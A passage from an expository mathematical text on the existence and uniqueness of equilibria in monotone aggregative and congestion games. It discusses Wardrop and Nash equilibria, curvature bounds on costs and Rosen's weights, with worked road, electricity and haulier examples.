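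The game has to be monotone only on the profiles that respect the limit. For example, with one good and unit cost c(X) = X(4 − X), the cost rises until X = 2 and then falls, so c is monotone under a limit of X ≤ 2 but not on larger ranges. If the limit fixes the aggregate, the shared part of the monotone inequality is zero, and concave utilities are enough for any c.

Jacquot and Wan's printed proof also covers costs with kinks, but that part has a small gap. It assumes that a weakly convergent sequence of slopes converges for each player separately, which the alternating profiles show can fail. One can close the gap by integrating the inequality that defines these slopes over an arbitrary group of players before taking the limit. Since the integrated inequality then holds in the limit for every group, the inequality itself holds in the limit for almost every player.

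### Rath's theorem

When there is no shared limit, Rath's 1992 theorem shows that a Wardrop equilibrium exists for continuous costs, even if the game is not monotone. This works because the other players affect each player only through the aggregate, which consists of T numbers, so one can look for a fixed point in T dimensions.

Suppose each player chooses an action that minimizes their cost at a given aggregate Y. These actions produce a new aggregate, and if it equals Y, the action profile is a Wardrop equilibrium. Some players may have several cost-minimizing actions, so each Y may lead to a set of new aggregates. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to such set-valued mappings. It requires the sets to be nonempty and convex, and the graph of the mapping to be closed.

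With a continuum of players, the sets are convex even if the costs are not. Suppose each player chooses x between 0 and 1, the unit cost is X − 1/2 and the private utility is x² − x, which is convex instead of concave. The cost is then x(X − 1/2) + x − x². This is strictly concave in x, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. Choosing 0 costs 0, and choosing 1 costs X − 1/2. If X is below 1/2, everyone prefers 1, and if X is above 1/2, everyone prefers 0. At X = 1/2 all players are indifferent and any share of them can choose 1, so the new aggregate can be any number from 0 to 1. This includes 1/2, so there is an equilibrium in which half the players choose 0 and half choose 1.

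This game has no equilibrium when three players take the average as given. The average of three actions that are each 0 or 1 is never 1/2, so either all three players would want to play 1 or all three would want to play 0. In both cases, the resulting average would differ from the one they took as given.

### Shared limits without monotonicity

The players' separate best choices may together break a shared limit, so this argument does not apply directly. Jacquot and Wan assume monotonicity in this case and conclude that nonatomic aggregative games that are not monotone probably need other approaches. For existence, a small change to the previous argument is enough. We hold the unit costs fixed and let the population as a whole, rather than each player separately, choose a lowest-cost profile among those that respect the limit.

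For an aggregate Y, let C_Y(x) be the total cost of the profile x when everyone faces Y:

C_Y(x) = ∫ [f_θ(x_θ, Y) − f_θ(s_θ, Y)] dθ.

Here s is a fixed allowed profile. Subtracting its cost does not change which profiles have the lowest cost, but it keeps the integral finite, because the common bound on the slopes also bounds each bracket.

Since C_Y is convex and continuous, the cost of a weak limit of profiles is at most the limit of their costs. It can be lower. With the cost x⁴/4, for instance, every alternating profile has average cost 1/8, while the limit profile with everyone at 1/2 has cost 1/64. Because the cost cannot jump up at a weak limit, weak compactness ensures that some allowed profile has the lowest cost.

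Let Φ(Y) be the set of aggregates of all the cheapest profiles. This set is convex, because a mixture of two cheapest profiles is also a cheapest profile. To check that the graph is closed, take aggregates Yⁿ that tend to Y, and cheapest profiles xⁿ at Yⁿ whose aggregates tend to X. A subsequence of the xⁿ tends weakly to an allowed profile x with aggregate X. As n grows, the difference between the costs at Yⁿ and at Y goes to zero for all allowed profiles at once, by continuity and the common bound. For any allowed profile z, this gives

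C_Y(x) ≤ lim inf C_Y(xⁿ) = lim inf C_{Yⁿ}(xⁿ) ≤ lim C_{Yⁿ}(z) = C_Y(z),

where lim inf is the lowest value that the sequence keeps coming close to. So x is a cheapest profile at Y, and X belongs to Φ(Y).

By Kakutani's theorem, some aggregate Y* belongs to Φ(Y*). This means that a profile x* with aggregate Y* is cheapest when the unit costs are those at Y*. No allowed move from x* initially lowers C_{Y*}, so

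∫ ⟨∇f_θ(x*_θ, Y*), x_θ − x*_θ⟩ dθ ≥ 0 for every allowed profile x.

Since Y* is the aggregate of x*, this is the variational inequality. Every step holds under Jacquot and Wan's other assumptions, without monotonicity. Monotonicity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a variational equilibrium to exist in their model.

In the electricity example, let Y_P be average peak use. If Y_P is below 2.5 kWh, peak electricity is cheaper, and the cheapest profiles use as much of it as possible. If Y_P is above 2.5, they use none. At exactly 2.5, any division is equally cheap, so Φ contains every average from 0 to 10, and 2.5 is a fixed point. Under a cap of 2 kWh, peak electricity is always cheaper, so the cheapest profiles use exactly 2 kWh and the fixed point is 2.

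The argument also works at the junction, where the monotone theorem does not apply. Suppose road 1 can carry an average of at most 8 units. When road 1 carries fewer than 5 units, road 2 has the lower cost, and the lowest-cost profiles put nothing on road 1. When road 1 carries more than 5 units, the lowest-cost profiles put the full 8 units on it. The fixed points are 0, 5 and 8, and all three are variational equilibria.

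Kakutani's example on the ball does not contradict this, because in that game a player's cost depends on infinitely many numbers chosen by the other player. Such games can arise when each player chooses a path over continuous time, and an equilibrium can then exist because the game is monotone. In *Monotone operator methods for Nash equilibria in non-potential games*, Briceño-Arias and Combettes study finitely many players whose actions lie in Hilbert spaces. They prove that a monotone game has an equilibrium if the set of profiles is closed, bounded and convex, and also under several other conditions.

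### Unbounded action sets

All the results so far assume bounded action sets, but many models have no natural bound. Suppose a single player chooses any real number x at cost eˣ. The game has no equilibrium, because a smaller x always has a lower cost. Its gradient, eˣ, is never zero, but it is strictly increasing and therefore strictly monotone, so the previous section's result shows only that the game has at most one equilibrium.

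Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games*, point out that convex costs and a monotone stacked gradient do not guarantee an equilibrium. They name two conditions that do, bounded action sets and strong monotonicity, but require neither in their model. Instead, they assume that an equilibrium exists.

To see why strong monotonicity helps, fix any allowed profile x₀. If F is strongly monotone with modulus α, then

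⟨F(x), x − x₀⟩ ≥ |x − x₀| · (α |x − x₀| − |F(x₀)|),

which is positive once the distance from x₀ exceeds |F(x₀)|/α. Now add an artificial limit that keeps profiles within some larger distance of x₀. The restricted problem has a solution x*. Comparing x* with x₀ gives ⟨F(x*), x* − x₀⟩ ≤ 0, so x* is at most |F(x₀)|/α away from x₀, and the artificial limit does not bind. A short enough move from x* towards any allowed profile also stays within it, so x* solves the original problem too.

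The proof also gives a region that must contain the equilibrium. In the two-firm market, the stacked gradient for Nash players at zero output is (−12, −12), with length about 17, and the modulus is 2. The equilibrium must therefore lie within about 8.5 units of zero output. It is at (3, 3), about 4.2 units away.

Strong monotonicity is used here only to make ⟨F(x), x − x₀⟩ positive far from x₀, which is a form of coercivity. In finite dimensions, the variational inequality for a continuous F with this property has a solution even if F is not monotone, because Hartman and Stampacchia's result guarantees a solution to the restricted problem.

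It is not enough for each player's cost to be coercive separately. Gao and Pavel (2019), in *Continuous-time Discounted Mirror-Descent Dynamics in Monotone Concave Games*, cite a result that an equilibrium exists on unbounded sets if each player's cost goes to infinity with the player's own action. But suppose that two players choose real numbers, and that their costs are

(x₁ − x₂)² and (x₂ − x₁ − 1)².

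Player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to be one ahead of player 1, so there is no equilibrium, even though the game is monotone and each player's cost goes to infinity with that player's own action. The game even has a convex potential, (x₁ − x₂)² − 2x₂, which decreases without bound when both actions increase together.

If both players must stay between 0 and b, the only equilibrium is (b, b). If a modeller sets b to 100 only to make the set bounded, the equilibrium will be (100, 100), and doubling b will double it.

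Adding a small strongly convex cost can reveal that a monotone game has no equilibrium. If each player incurs an extra cost of εx²/2, the game becomes strongly monotone and has exactly one equilibrium. For ε = 0.1 it is about (9.8, 10.2), and for ε = 0.01 about (99.8, 100.2). Tatarenko and Kamgarpour cite a theorem about monotone games with a Lipschitz continuous stacked gradient. If such a game has an equilibrium, the modified equilibria stay bounded as ε goes to zero and approach the equilibrium closest to the origin. Here they grow without bound, which confirms that the original game has no equilibrium.

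### Existence without monotonicity on unbounded sets

Briceño-Arias and Combettes give a weaker condition than strong monotonicity for a monotone F on the whole space. An equilibrium exists if F is norm coercive, meaning that the length of F(x) goes to infinity as the length of x does. The slope eˣ fails this condition because it goes to zero as x goes to minus infinity. Norm coercivity is not sufficient without monotonicity. For example, F(x) = x² + 1 on the real line goes to infinity in both directions but is never zero.

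In their paper of December 2025, revised in July 2026, Arefizadeh and Nedić replace monotonicity with a condition on J, the matrix of partial derivatives of F. If the action sets are unrestricted, F is norm coercive, and J is invertible wherever F is not zero, then F is zero somewhere. The proof uses a minimum of |F(x)|², which exists because F is norm coercive. The gradient 2JᵀF is zero at that minimum, so if F were not zero there, J could not be invertible. The function x² + 1 does not meet the condition at x = 0, where its slope is zero but its value is 1.

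For restricted action sets, Arefizadeh and Nedić apply the same idea to the normal mapping

N(v) = v − P(v) + F(P(v)),

where v may lie outside K. If N(v) = 0, then P(v) solves the variational inequality. This mapping has kinks where v crosses the edge of K, so their condition at such a point involves all averages of the limits of nearby derivative matrices. If N is norm coercive and no such matrix M gives MᵀN(v) = 0 unless N(v) is itself zero, the set of solutions is nonempty and compact.

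Their example is a game in which two players choose nonnegative numbers and have the costs

x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ and 3x₁x₂ + x₂²/2.

The stacked gradient is (x₁ + 2x₂, 3x₁ + x₂), and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). The game is not monotone, since a move of (1, −1) changes the gradient by (−1, 2), and the inner product of the two is −3. The game also violates the uniform P-function property, a weaker condition that researchers often use in place of monotonicity. That property requires the product of the move and the gradient change to be positive in at least one coordinate, but here the products are −1 and −2.

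The example shows that the theorem covers functions that are not P-functions, but ordinary coercivity is enough to prove that this game has an equilibrium. For nonnegative x₁ and x₂, ⟨F(x), x⟩ = x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + x₂² is at least |x|². If the players may also choose negative numbers, coercivity fails in the direction (1, −1), but the derivative condition still holds because the matrix of F has determinant −5, so the new theorem proves existence where coercivity does not.

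Arefizadeh and Nedić also prove that a unique equilibrium exists under a condition that compares the players' effects on their own marginal costs with their effects on each other's. For two players who each choose one number, each player's smallest effect on their own marginal cost must be positive, and the product of these two effects must exceed the product of the players' largest effects on each other's marginal costs. An earlier version by Parise and Ozdaglar also assumed Lipschitz continuous gradients, which is unnecessary.

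For example, suppose the costs are x₁²/2 + 3x₁x₂ and x₂²/2 − x₂. The own effects are both 1 and the cross effects are 3 and 0, so the condition holds. Player 2 chooses 1 whatever player 1 does, and player 1 responds with −3, so there is only one equilibrium. The junction has the same matrix of partial derivatives, [[1, 3], [0, 1]], but three equilibria. The results differ because these two players choose their numbers independently, whereas every driver at the junction must divide 10 units between the roads, so more traffic on one road means less on the other.

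The 2024 paper gives conditions under which even Minty's inequality has a solution when the mapping is not monotone. Suppose x* solves the variational inequality for a strongly monotone mapping G with modulus α, and F differs from G by at most d|x − x*| with d < α. Then x* satisfies Minty's inequality for F. On the real line, F(x) = x + 0.9x sin x is within 0.9|x| of G(x) = x, which has α = 1, so x* = 0 satisfies Minty's inequality for F. Yet F is not monotone, since its slope at x = π is about −1.8.

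When each player has a separate action set, a solution x* of Minty's inequality is a Nash equilibrium even if the costs are not convex, because the inequality implies that a player's cost never falls as that player alone moves away from x* in a straight line. By contrast, a solution of the original variational inequality may be the worst action available, as in the earlier example with cost x − x².

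## Finitely many players: when a player's own effect on the cost breaks monotonicity

If players take the aggregate as given, concave utilities and a monotone c always make the game monotone. A Nash player also counts the effect of their own action on c(X). This adds a term to the gradient that can help or hurt monotonicity, depending on the curvature of the shared cost and how unequal the players are.

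### The extra term in the gradient

Let n players have costs ⟨x_i, c(X)⟩ − u_i(x_i), where X is now the sum of their actions. By the product rule, player i's gradient is

c(X) + J(X)ᵀx_i − ∇u_i(x_i),

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of c. A price-taker's gradient lacks the middle term. If each unit cost depends only on its own total, the middle term has the entries x_{i,t} c_t′(X_t), the same own-effect term as in the two-firm market.

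In the monotone inequality, c(X) and the utilities contribute the same nonnegative amounts as before, with a sum in place of the integral. The new part is

Σ ⟨J(X)ᵀx_i − J(Y)ᵀy_i, x_i − y_i⟩.

### Affine costs are safe

If c(X) = CX + b, then J is the constant matrix C and the new part is Σ ⟨Cd_i, d_i⟩, where d_i = x_i − y_i. This sum is never negative if c is monotone. If c is strongly monotone with modulus β, the sum is at least β Σ |d_i|², and the game is strongly monotone even without private utilities. Paccagnan and colleagues prove this for costs that depend on the average of M actions, where the modulus is β/M.

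The own effect can therefore make an equilibrium unique. In the electricity example, let M households each count their effect on the two average loads. A household is content with its schedule when

X_O + x_O/M = 3X_P + 3x_P/M.

If every household uses a quarter of its energy at peak, then X_O = 3X_P and x_O = 3x_P, so the equation holds. This is the only Nash equilibrium, whether there are a hundred households or 30 million. The continuum game, however, has infinitely many equilibria with the same averages. But the modulus is only 2/M, which is below one ten-millionth for 30 million households, so almost any real preference about when to use electricity would outweigh it.

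*On Aggregative and Mean Field Games with Applications to Electricity Markets* (Paccagnan, Kamgarpour and Lygeros) proves that the equilibrium is unique for every finite number of players with an affine price and a quadratic private cost, if one of the two is strictly curved and the other is at least convex or monotone. It also gives an example with a convex utility. Two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, the unit cost is x₁ + x₂, and each player has the private utility x_i². Player 1's cost is x₁(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² = x₁x₂, and player 2's cost is also x₁x₂. Each player's own effect on the unit cost cancels the convex utility, so each cost is linear in the player's own action. Every profile in which at least one player chooses 0 is an equilibrium. The game is not monotone, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equilibria but their midpoint is not.

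### What happens when the cost curves

Consider a single road, or any other resource, with unit cost f(s) at total load s. If player i's share of the load is z_i units, the player's marginal cost is f(s) + z_i f′(s). Let the players' loads change at the rates u_i, and let σ be the sum of these rates. Player i's marginal cost then changes at the rate

f′(s)σ + f′(s)u_i + z_i f″(s)σ.

Multiplying by u_i and adding over the players gives

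f′(s)(Σ u_i² + σ²) + f″(s) σ Σ z_i u_i.

If this expression is never negative, integrating it along the line between two profiles shows that the game is monotone. With several resources, the total is the sum of one such expression per resource.

The first part is nonnegative when f is nondecreasing. The second is negative if f curves upwards and the big users cut back while the total rises. A big user's marginal cost can then go up even though that player uses less, because the steeper slope f′ multiplies a load that is still large. If f is affine, f″ is zero and the problem disappears.

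### How sharply the cost may rise

Harks determines exactly which costs preserve monotonicity in atomic splittable congestion games, where finitely many players divide their demand over shared resources. He assumes that f is twice continuously differentiable and nondecreasing and that s f(s) is convex. The last condition, equivalent to 2f′(s) + s f″(s) ≥ 0, makes each player's cost convex in their own use. It is weaker than the convexity of f that *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* assumes for finitely many players. For example, log(1 + s) is concave but meets Harks's condition.

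Under these assumptions, every n-player game with costs from a given class is monotone exactly when each f in the class satisfies

s f″(s) ≤ γ f′(s) for all s ≥ 0, with γ = 2 + 4/(n − 1).

Equivalently, f′(s)/s^γ never increases as s grows, so doubling the load multiplies the slope by at most 2^γ. For f(s) = s^d, the condition is d − 1 ≤ γ.

| Players | γ | Highest whole power of s allowed | Largest factor for the slope when the load doubles |
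| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 4 | about 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3 | about 7 |
| any number | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Sums of safe costs are safe, and adding a constant does not change whether a cost is safe. So every polynomial of degree at most three is safe for any number of players if its nonconstant terms have nonnegative coefficients.

The fourth-power formula of the Bureau of Public Roads satisfies the inequality for up to five players, but not for six. Wardrop's formula b/(1 − q/p) satisfies it as long as the flow q stays below (n + 1)/(2n) of the capacity p. This bound is three quarters of capacity for two players, and staying below half of capacity is enough for any number of players. A cost that is flat up to some positive load and then rises violates the inequality for every n, because the zero slope of the flat part remains zero when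 multiplied by any finite factor.

### The key inequality

The proof needs a lower bound on σ Σ z_i u_i. Changing the sign of all the u_i or rescaling them does not affect the argument, so we can take σ = 1. Since the loads z_i are nonnegative and add up to s, Σ z_i u_i is at least sk, where k is the smallest u_i. If k is nonnegative, there is nothing to prove.

Otherwise, write k = −r. Given that one rate is −r and all of them add up to 1, the sum of squares is smallest when the other n − 1 players share the rest equally:

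Σ u_i² ≥ r² + (1 + r)²/(n − 1).

Substituting this and simplifying gives

Σ u_i² + 1 − γr ≥ n(r − 1)²/(n − 1) ≥ 0.

So r is at most (Σ u_i² + 1)/γ, and Σ z_i u_i is at least −s(Σ u_i² + 1)/γ. When f″ ≥ 0, the whole expression for the resource is therefore at least

(f′(s) − s f″(s)/γ)(Σ u_i² + σ²),

which is nonnegative under Harks's condition. When f″ < 0, one needs an upper bound on σ Σ z_i u_i instead. Each σu_i is at most half of Σ u_i² + σ², and the convexity of s f(s) is then enough.

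The bound is exact at r = 1, where one player carries the whole load and reduces it at rate 1, while the others start from zero and each add 2/(n − 1). The expression then equals γf′(s) − s f″(s). If this is negative at some load, monotonicity fails even in a game with one resource and short intervals as action sets.

### Three players and a sixth power

Let n = 3 and f(s) = s⁶. Player 1 has a load of 1 and the other two have none. In the direction (−1, 1, 1), player 1 cuts back while the others increase, and the total rises at rate 1. At s = 1 the slope is 6 and the second derivative is 30, so the expression is

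6 · 3 + 6 · 1 + 30 · 1 · (−1) = 18 + 6 − 30 = −6.

Player 1's marginal cost rises at rate 30 even though player 1 uses less, and the marginal costs of players 2 and 3 rise at rate 12 each. Multiplying each rate by that player's change in use (−1, 1 and 1) and adding the products gives −30 + 12 + 12 = −6. If the players were price-takers, all three marginal costs would rise at rate 6 and the sum would be +6.

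Sufficiently concave private utilities can make up for this. In the direction (−1, 1, 1), which has squared length 3, the shortfall is 2 per unit of squared length. It is largest in a slightly different direction, the eigenvector for the lowest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the gradient's matrix of derivatives. That eigenvalue is 30 − √1026, or about −2.03. If every private utility is strongly concave with a modulus above √1026 − 30, the expression is positive in every direction at this point.

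The same modulus is large enough for every other way of dividing a total load of at most 1 among three players. For a fixed total and direction, the expression is linear in the z_i, so it is smallest when one player has the whole load. The shortfall in that case grows with the fifth power of the load, so if a resource can carry a load of 2, the modulus must be 32 times as large, about 65.

### Strict and strong versions

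For every n-player game to be strictly monotone, each cost must satisfy Harks's inequality, and f(s) + s f′(s), the marginal cost of a player alone on the resource, must be strictly increasing. This rules out constant costs but allows s⁵ for three players, even though s f″ equals γf′ at every load. In the worst case, the players who increase their use all have zero load. Since loads cannot be negative, this can happen only at an endpoint of the segment between two profiles, so the integral along the segment is still positive.

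For strong monotonicity, both γf′(s) − s f″(s) and 2f′(s) + s f″(s) must be positive at every load, including zero. This requires f′(0) > 0, which excludes s², but s² + 0.1s qualifies for any number of players. The modulus depends on how large the loads can become, so it can differ from game to game.

### When the Nash equilibrium is unique

The fixed-point argument shows that a Nash equilibrium exists, and the strict conditions guarantee that it is unique. Harks also proves a converse for classes of costs that are closed under positive affine transformations, meaning that if f belongs to the class, so does αf + β for every α > 0 and every real β. For such a class, every n-player game with closed, bounded and convex action sets has exactly one Nash equilibrium if and only if every cost in the class meets the two strict conditions.

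The proof uses the closure assumption because Harks's inequality involves only the derivatives of f, while the equilibria also depend on the level of f. If some f in the class violates the inequality, the proof works by choosing a suitable profile and adjusting the level of the cost until that profile is an equilibrium. Without closure, the adjusted cost might not belong to the class.

To show that this equilibrium is not unique, Harks uses the Brouwer degree, which assigns a sign to each well-behaved equilibrium. The signs add up to +1, but the constructed equilibrium has sign −1, so there must be others. Similarly, in one dimension, a continuous function that starts below zero and ends above it, but crosses zero downwards at some point, must also cross upwards at least twice.

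A game with three hauliers, adapted from this construction, shows the effect. There are three roads, and each haulier has 1 unit of traffic and a direct road of their own. A haulier can also divert traffic to a detour that uses both of the other roads. Each road has unit cost 5.1 + s⁶. If all three divert w units, each road carries 1 + w, and diverting slightly more changes a haulier's cost at the rate

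5.1 − (1 + w)⁵(5 − 19w).

At w = 0 the rate is 0.1, so no haulier wants to start diverting. The rate is zero at w ≈ 0.02 and w ≈ 0.083. Each haulier's cost is convex in their own choice, so all three profiles are Nash equilibria. The cost to each haulier is 6.10 at w = 0, about 6.35 at w ≈ 0.02 and about 7.27 at w ≈ 0.083.

Price-taking hauliers would never divert traffic, since a detour means paying for two roads instead of one. Nash hauliers divert some of theirs to lower the cost of the traffic they keep on their direct road. In the third equilibrium, the other hauliers' detours raise the slope of each road's cost from 6 to about 8.9, so each haulier's own diversion saves more on its remaining traffic, enough to make the detour worthwhile.

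With three players and nonconstant polynomial costs with nonnegative coefficients, six is the lowest degree at which this can happen, because all such polynomials up to degree five meet the strict conditions. The theorem also holds when every action set consists of the possible flows through a directed network. The hauliers' game shows that convex increasing costs and general convex action sets do not guarantee a unique Nash equilibrium, a question that *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* left open.

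A game can have a unique equilibrium even when its costs violate Harks's condition. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* cites a uniqueness result for convex increasing costs when each player divides a fixed demand over parallel links, possibly with limits on each link. Harks shows that such a game can fail to be monotone even with only two links. A modeller who knows the action sets may therefore be able to prove uniqueness for steeper costs than Harks's theorem allows.

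### Why more players make the bound tighter

γ falls as n grows, even though the continuum game needs no bound on curvature, because in Harks's worst case one player carries the whole load however many others there are. The others together increase their use by 2, and the sum of their squared changes is 4/(n − 1). This sum helps to keep the expression positive, but it shrinks as more players share the same increase. In the limit, one large player faces many small ones, whereas every player in the continuum game is small.

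If no player is large, much steeper costs are safe. Suppose that no player ever has more than a share ε of the load on any resource, so z_i ≤ εs. Then

Σ z_i² ≤ εs Σ z_i = εs².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ z_i u_i is at least −√ε · s|u|, where |u|² is the sum of the squared rates, and the same bound holds for its absolute value. Since |u|² + σ² ≥ 2|u||σ|, the expression for a resource with f″ ≥ 0 is at least

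(2f′(s) − √ε · s f″(s)) |u||σ|.

Monotonicity therefore holds if s f″(s) ≤ (2/√ε) f′(s), which for s^d means d ≤ 1 + 2/√ε. The condition allows degrees up to 5 if no player has more than a quarter of any load, and up to 21 if no player has more than one per cent. If a player may have the whole load (ε = 1), the limit is 3, the same as Harks's bound for any number of players.

The relevant share is a player's share of the load on each resource, not of total demand. A haulier with one per cent of a country's freight may be alone on a quiet road, where ε is 1. For a power cost above the limit, the small load on such a road keeps the shortfall small, so weakly curved private utilities may offset it.

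### Limits on each player's use

Paccagnan and colleagues obtain a condition from a limit on individual actions instead. In their model of electric vehicle charging, the price c in each hour depends on the average charging rate, no vehicle can charge faster than x̄, and there are no private utilities. They conclude that the game is strongly monotone for every number M of vehicles if the price is strictly increasing and

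c′ > x̄c″/8

at every possible average. The number 8 comes from the worst case in their proof, in which a quarter of the vehicles charge at full speed and the rest do not charge at all.

Suppose the price is (a + X)^d, where X is the average charging rate and a is other electricity demand per vehicle. If a is at least x̄, every degree d below 9 satisfies the condition.

This proof treats the own-effect term separately and does not use the positive term σ² that the shared cost contributes. If we keep that term, the argument about shares gives a different condition for convex prices,

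x̄c″ ≤ 2√M c′,

which is enough for monotonicity and less demanding once there are more than 16 vehicles. With 100 vehicles and a ≥ x̄, degrees up to 21 are then safe. As M grows, the condition eventually holds for any smooth price whose slope stays above some positive number.

The printed condition is not sufficient for concave prices. It always holds for an increasing concave price, because c″ is negative, but the proof needs a bound in the other direction. One counterexample has two vehicles, a single period with limit x̄ = 10, and the price 2 − e^(−X). If the other vehicle does not charge, a vehicle that charges x pays x(2 − e^(−x/2)), which is concave for x above 4, so the game cannot be monotone. The condition is sufficient if one also assumes, as Harks does, that Xc(X) is convex. The square-root price in the charging simulation satisfies this assumption.

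The more players there are, the less strongly concave their private utilities need to be to offset each player's own effect on the cost. When c depends on the average, this effect lowers the modulus by at most x̄c″/(8M), so the game is strongly monotone if c is convex and nondecreasing and the utilities have a modulus above this bound. Paccagnan and colleagues apply this result to drivers who dislike leaving their preferred route. In their model, travel times are constant until a road nears capacity and then rise, so Harks's condition fails. With data for the road network of Oldenburg, Germany, the drivers' preferences make the game strongly monotone if there are at least 17 drivers.

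### From Nash to Wardrop equilibria

In a large population, a player loses little by ignoring their own effect on the average. Paccagnan and colleagues show that, at any Wardrop equilibrium, no player can gain more than 2RL/M by deviating, where R bounds the size of every action and L bounds how fast a player's cost changes with the average. This bound requires neither monotonicity nor convexity. But it does not imply that the Nash and Wardrop profiles are close, because a player may have many different actions that cost almost the same.

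Strong monotonicity gives a bound on the distance. Let x be a variational Nash equilibrium and y a variational Wardrop equilibrium, with stacked gradients F_N and F_W. If F_N is strongly monotone with modulus α, then

α|x − y|² ≤ ⟨F_N(x) − F_N(y), x − y⟩ ≤ ⟨F_W(y) − F_N(y), x − y⟩.

The second step combines the two variational inequalities with a bound on the difference between the two gradients, which is at most L/M for each player and L/√M for the whole list. This gives |x − y| ≤ L/(α√M), so a typical player's action differs between x and y by at most about L/(αM). The same bound holds if F_W is strongly monotone with modulus α instead.

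For example, suppose M firms face a price of 12 minus their average output, and each has capacity 12 and a cost of x²/2 for producing x. Each firm produces 6 at the Wardrop equilibrium and 12/(2 + 1/M) at the Nash equilibrium. With 100 firms, the difference is 0.03 per firm, while the bound is 0.12.

If strong monotonicity comes only from each player's own effect on the cost, α is of order 1/M and the bound is useless. A better proof would not help, because in the electricity example the only Nash equilibrium stays far from most of the Wardrop equilibria, no matter how many households there are. The average actions do converge in general. Without private utilities, and with a price that is strongly monotone with modulus β, the average actions in the Nash and Wardrop equilibria differ by at most √(2RL/(βM)).

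These results compare two equilibria of the same finite game. One can also split the players into smaller ones and compare the resulting Nash equilibria with the equilibrium of a continuum game. Jacquot and Wan describe a result of this kind by Haurie and Marcotte (1985), who replace each original player with ever smaller players of equal size while keeping the total weight constant. Wan later allowed the smaller players to differ in size.

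Splitting each haulier in the detour game into two independent firms with half a unit each already makes a difference. If all six firms divert the same share w of their traffic, the rate at which a firm's cost changes when it diverts more becomes

5.1 + (1 + w)⁵(10w − 2).

This is 3.1 at w = 0 and increases with w, so it is never zero. The two equilibria with equal detours therefore no longer exist. The profile without detours is the only remaining equilibrium in which all firms divert equally, and it is also the only Wardrop equilibrium.

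In an appendix, Jacquot and Wan extend the convergence result to continuum games in which every player may be different and players may share a limit on the aggregate. The number of players in the finite games must grow, each player's share of the population must shrink to zero, and the action sets, costs and shared limits must approach those of the continuum game. Each player's cost must also be convex when it includes the player's own effect on the aggregate. The error bound has an extra term for the largest own effect in any player's gradient, and this term must go to zero.

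If the continuum game is strongly monotone, the Nash profiles converge to its equilibrium. If it is only aggregatively strongly monotone, the aggregates converge. The finite games do not have to be monotone and may have several Nash equilibria. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* points out, for routing games, that the limit is the same whichever equilibrium the players reach in each game.

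## Players who face different costs or different aggregates

Most of the results so far assume that all players face the same unit costs c(X). But a courier loses more from an hour in traffic than a tourist does, and people often respond to their neighbours rather than to the whole population. If the players' costs differ only in scale, a change of units makes the game monotone again. Other differences can lead to several equilibria even though every unit cost rises with use.

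### Costs that differ in scale

Suppose half the players have the cost xX and the other half 9xX, where X is the average action and there are no private utilities. If each player in the first half raises x by 1 and each player in the second half lowers it by 1/3, the average rises by 1/3. Marginal costs then rise by 1/3 in the first half and by 3 in the second, and the monotone expression is

½ · 1/3 · 1 + ½ · 3 · (−1/3) = −1/3.

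The game is not monotone. But a player who minimizes 9xX makes the same choices as one who minimizes xX, so we can divide the second half's cost by 9 without changing the equilibria. Everyone then has the cost xX, and the expression becomes the square of the change in X, which is 1/9 here. The rescaled game is aggregatively strongly monotone, so all equilibria of the original game have the same average.

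This works for any costs of the form a_θ⟨x, c(X)⟩ − u_θ(x) with a_θ > 0. Dividing by a_θ gives every player the same shared cost term ⟨x, c(X)⟩ and turns the private utility into u_θ/a_θ, which is still concave. With infinitely many players, a_θ should stay above some positive number, so that the slopes of u_θ/a_θ still have a common bound.

Drivers who value time differently are an example, even if they also pay fixed tolls. If we divide each driver's cost by their value of time, the travel-time term is the same for everyone, and the toll becomes a linear term in the driver's own flow. We can count this linear term as part of the driver's private utility. Jacquot and Wan mention earlier work by Marcotte and Zhu on continuum games whose players differ through a linear parameter in their cost.

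Without rescaling, any difference between the a_θ makes the expression negative for some change, but a small difference makes it only slightly negative. For the costs a_θxX, its lowest value per unit of squared distance is half the difference between the mean of the a_θ and their root mean square. For a = 1 and a = 9, this is (5 − √41)/2, or about −0.70, so private utilities that are strongly concave with modulus 0.71 would make the game monotone in its original units. For a = 1 and a = 1.1, a modulus of 0.001 would be enough.

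### Rosen's weights

Rosen included such changes of units in his uniqueness condition. For finitely many players with marginal costs F_i, his diagonal strict concavity requires positive weights r_i such that

Σ r_i ⟨F_i(x) − F_i(y), x_i − y_i⟩ > 0 for all profiles x ≠ y.

With all weights equal to 1, this is strict monotonicity. If such weights exist and each player has a separate action set, there is at most one equilibrium. The earlier uniqueness proof still works. If x and y are both equilibria, no player's product ⟨F_i(x) − F_i(y), x_i − y_i⟩ is positive, so the weighted sum is not positive either, and so x = y. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends the condition to some further games with concave payoffs.

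Suppose two players each choose one number and have linear marginal costs. Let p₁ and p₂, both positive, be the effects of the players' actions on their own marginal costs, and let q₁ and q₂ be the effects of the other player's action. Suitable weights exist exactly when p₁p₂ > q₁q₂. The earlier game with costs x₁²/2 + 3x₁x₂ and x₂²/2 − x₂ is not monotone, but with weights 1 and 3 the expression becomes d₁² + 3d₁d₂ + 3d₂², which is positive for every nonzero change. For the costs x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ and 3x₁x₂ + x₂²/2, no weights work because 1 · 1 < 2 · 3.

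The weights do affect the result if the players share a limit. Rosen's theorem then gives one equilibrium for each suitable choice of weights, in which player i's shadow price for the limit is proportional to 1/r_i. In Facchinei and Kanzow's two-player example, the weights 1 and 3 have the same effect as multiplying player 2's cost by 3, which moves the variational equilibrium in player 2's favour. Rescaling costs to make such a game monotone therefore also determines which equilibrium is the variational one.

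### When no weights help

Load-dependent tolls can make suitable weights impossible. Suppose extra traffic lengthens delays on road 1 and raises the toll on road 2, and group A minds delay three times as much as group B. Measured in money, the unit costs are (3X₁, X₂) for A and (X₁, X₂) for B. If the players can change their use of each road separately, the weighted unit costs must be equal on each road, since any difference makes the expression negative for some change. This requires r_B = 3r_A on road 1 and r_B = r_A on road 2, and no positive weights satisfy both.

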